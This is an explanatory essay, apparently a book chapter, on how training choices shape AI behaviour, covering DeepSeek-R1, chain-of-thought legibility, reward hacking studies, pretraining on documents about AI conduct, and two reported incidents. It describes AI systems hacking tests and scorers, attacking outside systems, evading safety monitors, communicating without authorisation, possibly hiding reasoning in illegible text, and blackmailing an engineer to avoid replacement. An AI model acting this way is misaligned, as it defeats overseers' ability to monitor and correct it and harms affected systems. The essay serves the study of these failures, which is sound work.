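An anchor contains information about what people do, but not about whether they should. If two actions earn the same reward, the KL penalty is smallest when the policy copies the anchor exactly. Suppose 70% of recorded drivers fail to stop for a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, and the reward penalizes only collisions. If nobody gets hit and stopping doesn't reduce the reward, the trained car will also fail to stop 70% of the time.

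Training can correct bad habits that reduce the reward. When the 30-minute anchor in the driving study drove one car among replayed traffic, it reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road only about 37% of the time, compared with about 97% for the policy trained with it. The anchor still improved how the trained cars dealt with others, so an anchor doesn't need to be skilful to pass on useful conventions. But a habit that doesn't affect the reward, such as frightening a cyclist without touching them, can persist through training.

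Diplodocus also learned from human games how players propose an alliance, but the score determined whether keeping one was worthwhile. One expert said that Diplodocus-Low signalled its alliances "in very human ways". Another complained that it seemed to reconsider them every turn, sometimes abandoning a partner before their cooperation had paid off. Betraying an ally is fair play in Diplomacy, but a system that handled business deals this way would be easy to work with at first and then break its word when that served its goal.

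Developers can choose better people for a system to imitate. Cornelisse and colleagues used only recordings of cars driven by Waymo's expert drivers, partly because they had no guarantee that the surrounding motorists drove well. They made that judgment before training began, and the anchor could not have filtered out bad driving. If they had recorded ordinary drivers in a city where hardly anyone stops for pedestrians, the same method could have produced a car that fitted in well with local traffic but rarely stopped for pedestrians.

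## Language models trained on automatically checked rewards

A simulator can detect a crash automatically, and an even simpler program can check the answer to a sum. Developers use this second kind of check to train language models to reason. The model works through a problem in writing and earns a reward if its answer is correct. Nobody has to rate the work, so the training doesn't depend on raters' time or expertise.

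These models learn "from scratch" only in a loose sense, since they start from a base model pretrained on human text. They need that pretraining because an outcome reward can only strengthen behavior the model already produces at least occasionally.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, step by step

The base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the text included so much mathematics and code that the base model could already write plausible solutions, so the role of reinforcement learning was to pick out the good ones. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI trains its chat models partly on human ratings, so R1-Zero may have indirectly picked up some of the raters' preferences.

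Each round of training had four steps:

1. The program picked a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics or programming.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning in one marked section and its final answer in another.
3. A set of rules gave each attempt an accuracy reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed a series of tests, and a format reward for using the marked sections.
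4. The program compared the 16 rewards and made the better attempts more likely.

For the comparison, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose all the attempts use the right format and four of the 16 are correct. Each correct one then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores 3.87, so training pushes harder towards a rare success. If all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and the question teaches the model nothing.

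The model wrote about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 rounds. Having people check them would have cost about $16 million at $3 each, the price Wen and colleagues paid for a correct human judgment. DeepSeek estimates that computing for the whole run cost about $202,000.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Both later scores are well above the average human competitor's.

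The model's reasoning also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and one intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek's researchers present this checking as a strategy the model developed by itself. The reward made it more common, but the base model had already read a lot of text in which people write "wait" when they notice a mistake.

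A KL penalty did little to preserve that human starting point. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 rounds the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. By the end of training, the penalty therefore kept the model close to its own recent behaviour rather than to the base model.

### Making the reasoning readable again

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. The accuracy reward did not discourage this, since two correct attempts earned the same reward even if a person could follow only one of them. Similarly, nothing in self-play pushed the cars on the unmarked road toward the side that people use. R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions and at open-ended writing, which its rule-based rewards could not check.

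To build R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added human influence in several places. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used these rewrites as examples to rewrite more of the reasoning, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of such examples before starting reinforcement learning.

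During the reinforcement learning, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. A correct attempt with 60% of those words in the target language received 0.4 less reward than one written entirely in it. In a separate test on a smaller model, language mixing got steadily worse without this reward. Adding it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

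Next, they collected about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the improved model, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was otherwise hard to read. They trained the base model on these, then ran a last stage of reinforcement learning that combined the automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
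|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Base model after the rewritten examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After the first reinforcement learning stage | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The finished model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and did about as well on the AIME, but it did worse on the science questions. Making its output more readable may have lowered its science score, though the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Its open-ended answers improved most in the last stage, which used the preference rewards.

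DeepSeek used those preference rewards in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 rounds. When it used them for more rounds, the helpfulness score kept rising but the model got worse at competitive programming. Learned rewards are generally prone to this kind of over-optimisation. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the harmlessness model scored the reasoning too.

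These repairs mainly made R1 easier for people to work with, but DeepSeek acknowledges that some could also mislead them. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and the researchers warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Whether illegible reasoning does any work

The language reward counts words, so nonsense in a single language would earn the full reward. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose examined whether people can follow the reasoning of 14 models. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, and developers hope to read it for signs of harmful plans.

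Jose reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, another reasoning model, often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was much more legible. Reasoning became less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to produce less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained in the same way.

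He also cut the reasoning off where it became illegible and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests the illegible parts were useful. But the cut also removed any legible steps that came later, and a person would also do worse if stopped halfway through a calculation.

The results for R1 depended on which company hosted it. Jose had used a copy hosted by Targon. He asked it 100 science questions three times each, without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated this with a copy hosted by Novita.

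| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's copy of R1 produced more legible reasoning and more accurate answers, so Targon had probably set the model up badly. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Neither copy is a perfect standard, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself.

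Jose found this convincing and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had given some reasoning a high illegibility score when it was merely hard to follow. But he stood by the finding that models get some use out of illegible text. In another of his tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legible attempts were hardly more likely to be correct overall than illegible ones.

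The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nostalgebraist meant that the gibberish didn't help R1 more than legible reasoning would have. Jose is concerned that a model might do useful reasoning in text that people can't read, even if that isn't the best way for it to reason. That concern matters more to someone monitoring a model for harmful plans, while Nostalgebraist's point matters more to a developer deciding whether to insist on legibility, because it suggests that doing so would barely hurt performance.

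Jose's paper considers several explanations for illegible text. The model might be hiding information in it, which is called steganography. The odd words might also be leftovers from training that do little or nothing. GRPO makes the second explanation plausible because it gives one score to the whole attempt. If a stray word appears in a correct solution, training makes that word more likely, along with the steps that solved the problem. One commenter on the repeat study considered such text harmless, like the gradual drift of any language.

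Later work has tried to measure legibility more carefully. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a typical person could follow it, and separately on whether it includes every important step. Reasoning in a language the user can't read could score 0 on the first scale and 4 on the second, and translating it would let the user follow it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue for testing whether weaker models can follow the reasoning, since developers increasingly use weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

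Readable reasoning can still mislead. In a 2026 incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic later tested the transcript with a monitor that reads such reasoning, and the monitor missed the attack because it treated the model's claim as true.

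### Reward hacking and how it spreads

A model can't flatter a fixed rule as it can a human rater, but it can still satisfy the rule in ways the programmer didn't intend, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might tamper with the testing software so that every test appears to pass. DeepSeek reduced the risk by using thorough tests and leaving out mathematical proofs, which it couldn't check reliably.

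In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that this kind of cheating could lead to wider misbehaviour. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), MacDiarmid's team taught a model about several ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in its instructions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The documents alone did not have this effect, which suggested that the reinforcement learning was responsible.

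Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the study on four openly available models. In one version, they used about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. In the other, the instructions described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat at most of the penalty settings tried.

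The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs with documents, the average rate across six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the misbehaviour came from one test, which measures whether the model will frame a colleague. In the run with the highest average, the model did so 65% of the time but averaged only about 2.4% on the other five tests. That run's comparison model, trained the same way but with no opportunity to cheat, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

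Two further results complicate Anthropic's explanation. For two of the models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers used both the documents and the instructions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before. Learning to cheat can evidently lead to other misbehaviour, but how much depends on the model and the rest of its training.

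The replication also gives another reason not to rely on readable reasoning. The larger Olmo model sometimes wrote out a genuine attempt to solve the problem, then cheated without having mentioned it. This was more common with a stronger KL penalty, possibly because the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the model would have written before training, even as its final answers changed.

Anthropic's next study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), used a larger model and more realistic training. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems to get an answer key, interfered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

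But the model behaved well when there was no obvious grader, or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. They say that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed a problem.

A model can learn to pursue the grader's approval without cheating, which makes the problem harder to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measure this by training two copies of a model on synthetic documents that make opposite claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, while the second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style 80% of the time and the second copy uses it 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would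 have a gap of about zero.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the models' response to other authorities, such as OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The late version's honesty also depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or success.

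### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

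The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They also wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, in which case a stolen answer would not have been enough. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%, and describes their behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking.

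This fits the pattern in Qi and colleagues' simulations, but it doesn't prove that outcome rewards caused the attack. The agents had also been through pretraining and other post-training, and there was no comparison group of otherwise identical agents trained without those rewards. METR did not investigate earlier incidents during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also blamed the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their habit of adopting one another's goals.

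Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own incidents. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that led Claude Mythos 5 to treat the real internet as a simulation. Such reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it.

### Attempts to fix the reward

The most direct remedy is to find and repair the tasks that reward cheating. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers monitor what models do in their training environments and attack those environments themselves to find weaknesses. But they expect this to get harder as models become more capable, since a better model can find loopholes that its developers missed.

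They also recommend *inoculation prompting* to limit the damage from the cheating that remains. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the check is acceptable in this exercise. The model may still learn to cheat, but because it is following instructions when it does, it should be less likely to learn that breaking rules is generally acceptable.

Other remedies broaden what the reward covers. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer rate is still high, and Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

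OpenAI plans to make more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the company says these graders will reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These rewards would have given the agents that faced impossible tasks a better option than attacking the scorer.

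It also gives up some of the simplicity that made automatic rewards attractive. A program can check a sum, but someone has to decide which shortcuts count as cheating and when it is reasonable to give up. If the grader rewards giving up too readily, a model could learn to declare every difficult task broken. And a model that already acts on its beliefs about the grader may learn only that this grader rewards different things, as Højmark and colleagues warn, and go back to cheating when it thinks its methods aren't being graded.

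## Putting values into pretraining

Better graders affect a model late in its training, after it has been trained on trillions of tokens of text. Some researchers instead try to set a model's values during pretraining, hoping that values learned together with language and facts will last better than values added afterwards. There is good evidence that the choice of pretraining text changes how a model answers questions about its own conduct. The evidence that these changes last is weaker, and some evidence suggests they don't.

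### Labelling good and bad text

A model trained to imitate internet text learns to produce insults, leaked phone numbers and sloppy code. Deleting all such text from the training data tends to make models less capable. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to train models on bad text without teaching them to reproduce it.

They trained small language models from scratch, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. The models had to avoid toxic language, avoid personal information, or follow the standard style guide for Python code. For each task, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

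| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | The developer deletes documents with a low average score |
| Conditional training | The model reads it with a "bad" marker in front |
| Unlikelihood training | Training makes its words less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in training than high-scoring text |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores below the model's own estimate |

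Conditional training gave the best balance of clean output and general ability. It puts a "good" marker before each sentence whose score passes a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then trains on the marked text in the usual way, by learning to predict it, and so learns which kind of sentence follows each marker. To use the model, a developer starts the text with the "good" marker.

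If the model has learned this perfectly, the probability it gives to a sentence $x$ after that marker is

$$P(x\mid \text{good})=\frac{P(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Suppose 90% of sentences are good. Each good sentence becomes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely, and the probability of each bad one falls to zero. The odds between two sentences that both pass the threshold stay the same, however far apart their scores are. In the earlier RLHF example with a weak KL penalty, a reward gap of 1 multiplied the odds by 22,026. Conditional training therefore puts much less pressure on a model to exploit the scorer's mistakes, but it also puts no pressure on the model to score above the threshold.

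On the toxicity task, the average score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. The models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tasks, though the coding model did worse. Korbak and colleagues report that Google later got good results against toxicity by adding such markers to only a fraction of a model's pretraining text.

They also tested whether starting early helps, by switching ordinary models to conditional training 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining. These models produced 1.8 and 2.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.3 for the model trained with markers throughout. That model was also more resistant to another language model that wrote prompts to provoke leaks. The attacker took ten rounds of improvement to reach the leak rate it got from one of the later-switched models after one round.

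In their online summary of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers suggest a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but admit they have no strong evidence for it. The model with markers throughout had trained on two to ten times as much marked text as the models that started on it later, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of training on more marked text. The same scorers both supplied the training signal and judged the results. The researchers also expect the method to need more data than RLHF to produce an assistant like ChatGPT.

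Human raters still have a role here, because the toxicity scorer was trained on their judgments of online comments. They judged text that the model reads rather than text it writes, so it didn't matter that a language model with random weights writes gibberish.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether pretraining text also affects more serious behavior than swearing, such as what a model does when it could gain by deceiving people or seizing power. The internet is full of stories and essays about AI systems that turn on their makers, and a model that learns it is an AI might act like them. The researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

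They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Starting from random weights, each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called *midtraining*. One model trained on the unfiltered text. The second trained on a version without documents that mentioned terms such as "HAL 9000" or "large language models", or that combined words like "robot" and "kills". This filter removed about 9% of the text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents.

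The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. In each one, an AI faces a tempting choice and either behaves well or gives in, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. Each covered question had about 2,800 documents of each kind. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

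| Pretraining text | Covered questions | Uncovered questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in many of the good examples considers the harmful option and rejects it, while the filtered model had read almost nothing about such decisions. The improvement also carried over to questions without matching documents.

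For the last column, all four models received the same post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. They then answered under an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". The gap between the first and last models narrowed from 36 to 25 percentage points, so post-training closed only part of it. The added documents lowered the model's scores on seven tests of general ability by about four points on average.

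### What the questions can measure

A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time. So would a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. The unfiltered model was close to that, at 45%, and favoured one position more than the other models tested. Some of the fall to 9% may therefore come from understanding the questions better. Better understanding can't fully explain the documents' effect, though, because misaligned documents raised the rate to 74% in another version of the experiment.

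Claude Opus 4.5 wrote every question and both of its options, including the questions without matching documents. If it tended to word the aligned options in a recognisable way, the documents could have taught a model to spot the wording. Tice and colleagues also measured only written choices, because models of this size can't do much as agents.

Post-training can probably do more than the ordinary model's 34% rate after post-training suggests. The safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the questions were about deception, power and avoiding shutdown. Two openly available models that weren't trained on the synthetic documents did better on the same questions with the same instruction. OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option 8% of the time, and OLMo 3 7B did so 13% of the time. These results show that a model can score well without special documents,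 but the two models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, including better general ability, so the comparison can't show what lowered their rates.

### Early or late

The researchers also tried adding the documents only during midtraining (roughly the last 10% of base-model training) or in a short extra stage of one billion tokens after it. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion in the original experiment.

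| When the model read the documents | Well-behaved AI: base model | Well-behaved AI: after post-training | Misbehaving AI: base model | Misbehaving AI: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Extra stage at the end | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Midtraining alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that remained after post-training, and the short extra stage produced nearly all of it. This is convenient for developers, who can add documents to an existing base model. It also weakens the theory that a model has to learn its values from the start of training, because in these tests the well-behaved examples worked about as well when they were added late.

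More strangely, a model that had read the misaligned documents throughout had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than one that had never seen them, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training works better when the model already has a clear idea of bad behaviour. But adding the same kind of documents late left the model worse than the baseline. The first model's misalignment rate also started to fall during midtraining, while it was still reading more of these documents. The researchers have no good explanation. They trained only one model per condition, so chance could have played a part.

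### Larger models and harder tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, who led the 2023 experiments, and his colleagues at OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using automatically checked rewards in mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

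On the two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. Outside that format, the differences mostly disappeared. In conversations, the two copies that had read documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

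The documents about misbehaving AI sometimes helped more than those about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that either kind makes the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. The documents may instead have taught the models to recognise when they were being tested.

Anthropic got a more encouraging result with different documents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained base models on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. In one test, set in a fictional office, the model can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. By the time of the report, Anthropic had used these techniques, along with others, on every production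 model from Claude Opus 4.5 on.

The two companies' results may not conflict. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so their later training pushed in the same direction as the documents and was an easier test of whether values last.

The content differed too. Tice and colleagues found that fiction helped little, but their stories included *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a cheerful AI companion, and most of the text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories narrated the AI character's reasoning, including how it stayed composed in difficult conversations. An informative next experiment would be to use Anthropic's documents in OpenAI's training and OpenAI's documents in Anthropic's.

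Post-training may work as well as pretraining if developers choose its content with equal care. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell from 22% to about 1%. Training the model on thousands of examples of an AI simply refusing temptations like those in the tests had reduced the rate only to 15%.

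Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported something similar for reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, which persisted under adversarial pressure. What a model learns about good behaviour may matter more than when it learns it.

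### Whether later training wears the values away

The main argument for starting early is that language models resist further training and tend to return to behaviour they learned in pretraining, a finding by Ji and colleagues (2025) that Tice and colleagues cite. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, this rebound is stronger in larger models.

Anthropic believes something like this happened to Claude 4. The model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When it worked as an agent with tools, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

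Tice and colleagues tested directly for the rebound by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless quiz questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed roughly at their post-training levels. The documents' effect lasted, but so did the improvements from post-training, which should have worn off according to the theory.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their model had to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. They first midtrained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules and ignore price. They then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable, so the model could have learned either to follow the charter or to maximize profit. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of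 the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the most profitable crew won, contrary to the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The 2% figure makes the charter's influence look weaker than it was. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured profit. Even so, real post-training data probably contains many such examples, because an agent that is rewarded whenever it finishes a task will sometimes earn the reward by cutting corners.

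The documents were also a poor substitute for examples. The charter had seven clauses, and in another experiment the training examples covered only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time if its training had included documents about them, compared with 19% if it hadn't. When the researchers used a different model and replaced the training examples with reinforcement learning, the documents raised adherence to the charter by only 8 percentage points, instead of 34. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in a simple artificial setting. They expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones copied for the study.

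Their result can be reconciled with the rebound that Ji and colleagues found. The habits that return come from pretraining as a whole, which involves trillions of tokens. A few hundred million tokens added near the end may not have such a lasting effect. If so, developers who add them late to save compute give up much of the durability they wanted from the method.

Narrow training on bad examples also overrides the effect of the documents. When developers train a model to give harmful medical or financial advice, it often starts to behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Tice and colleagues found that this happened to all four of their models, and the one pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI was not reliably better protected.

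In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to build that protection in. Their documents describe a mode, named by an invented token, in which AI systems misbehave for research purposes but otherwise behave normally. The researchers then trained the model on harmful advice while telling it that it was in this mode, and tested it outside the mode.

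A model with 120 billion parameters that had read the documents misbehaved at an average rate of 17% on broad tests, compared with 41% for a model that had not. The method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the training instructions brought back some of the bad behaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, gave similar protection on the broad tests and better protection against the harmful advice itself.

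### Proposals to raise a model

Some researchers want to change far more than 1% of the text. "Safety pretraining" (Maini and colleagues, 2025) is the more tested version of this idea. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that including some toxic material in pretraining can lead to safer models, and OpenAI cites it for paraphrasing such material to add context. Like the "bad" markers, this paraphrasing lets a model learn what harmful text is without learning to imitate it.

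Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, go much further, but they offer an argument and no experiments. They think a model should learn its values from the first token, as a child does, so that it can't easily use its knowledge without them. They propose five changes to the training text:

- A single "I" experiences everything. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*."
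- Facts arrive as part of lived experience, such as a lesson on forestry from a kind grandfather.
- The "I" takes part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- Simple material comes before difficult material, in ethics as well as in mathematics.
- The text reflects a chosen set of values from the start.

Aydin and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments with human preferences as encouraging. Those experiments support early training on good and bad labels, but they did not test a first-person narrator or a childlike order of lessons. Later work found that using documents only in a short final stage worked about as well as using them throughout. This is evidence against the need to start at the first token, at least for the behaviour measured, but it leaves open whether a wholly rewritten corpus would make values harder to remove.

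*A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* makes a related proposal, also untested. The training text would include realistic human behaviour, selfishness included, but would put tags around everything an AI says or does and show the AI always behaving well. The tags are meant to let the model understand people without copying their motives. The essay rejects an earlier version of the idea, training entirely on synthetic text in which everyone cares about the good of humanity, because such a model would never have encountered real people and might misunderstand them badly.

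### Authors in place of raters

If a developer discovers that raters have been rewarding flattery, it can collect new comparisons and repeat post-training, which took little computing for InstructGPT. Correcting values that run through the pretraining text means training the model again from scratch. Each small model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues cost about $35,000, and a leading company's model costs far more. A late training stage of one billion tokens would have added only about 0.2% to the text their models read, although the developer would still have to redo post-training. If the values turn out to be wrong, the same durability that protects good values from tampering makes the mistakes harder to correct.

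The method also changes who decides what counts as good behaviour. Conflicting judgments at least appear in ratings data before aggregation hides them, but with synthetic documents the author settles the matter in advance. Tice and colleagues drew their scenarios from sources that included 53 posts from Anthropic's blog, 33 from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and 25 essays by Joe Carlsmith. Claude turned these into questions with a right answer, and other language models wrote documents to match. In the question about designing a successor, the right answer is to follow the developers' official specification. Many people would agree, but nobody asked them, or asked what the model should do if the specification were harmful.

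*Positive Alignment* warns against data that reflects a single group, such as "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco", and recommends adding ethical traditions from many cultures. Anthropic's documents describe Claude's constitution, and Willison noticed that its outside reviewers included two Catholic clergy. A developer could also write documents based on principles the public chose.

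Raters may also influence the documents indirectly. Aydin and colleagues suggest having an existing assistant rewrite the training text to pass its values on to the new model. If human ratings had taught that assistant to flatter, the new model could learn the habit from the start of its training.

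## Building social motives into the learner

A model raised on first-person stories, as Aydin and colleagues propose, would still only be learning to predict text. Children also have a reward system, which makes some things feel good or bad before anyone teaches them anything. Some researchers want to give AI a similar reward function, so that it comes to care about people through its own experience rather than through raters' verdicts.

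The idea rests on a view of the brain as having two parts, described in the Asterisk magazine article *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. One part learns from experience, much like a neural network that starts with random weights. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that steer the learning.

### Why people trust a human overseer

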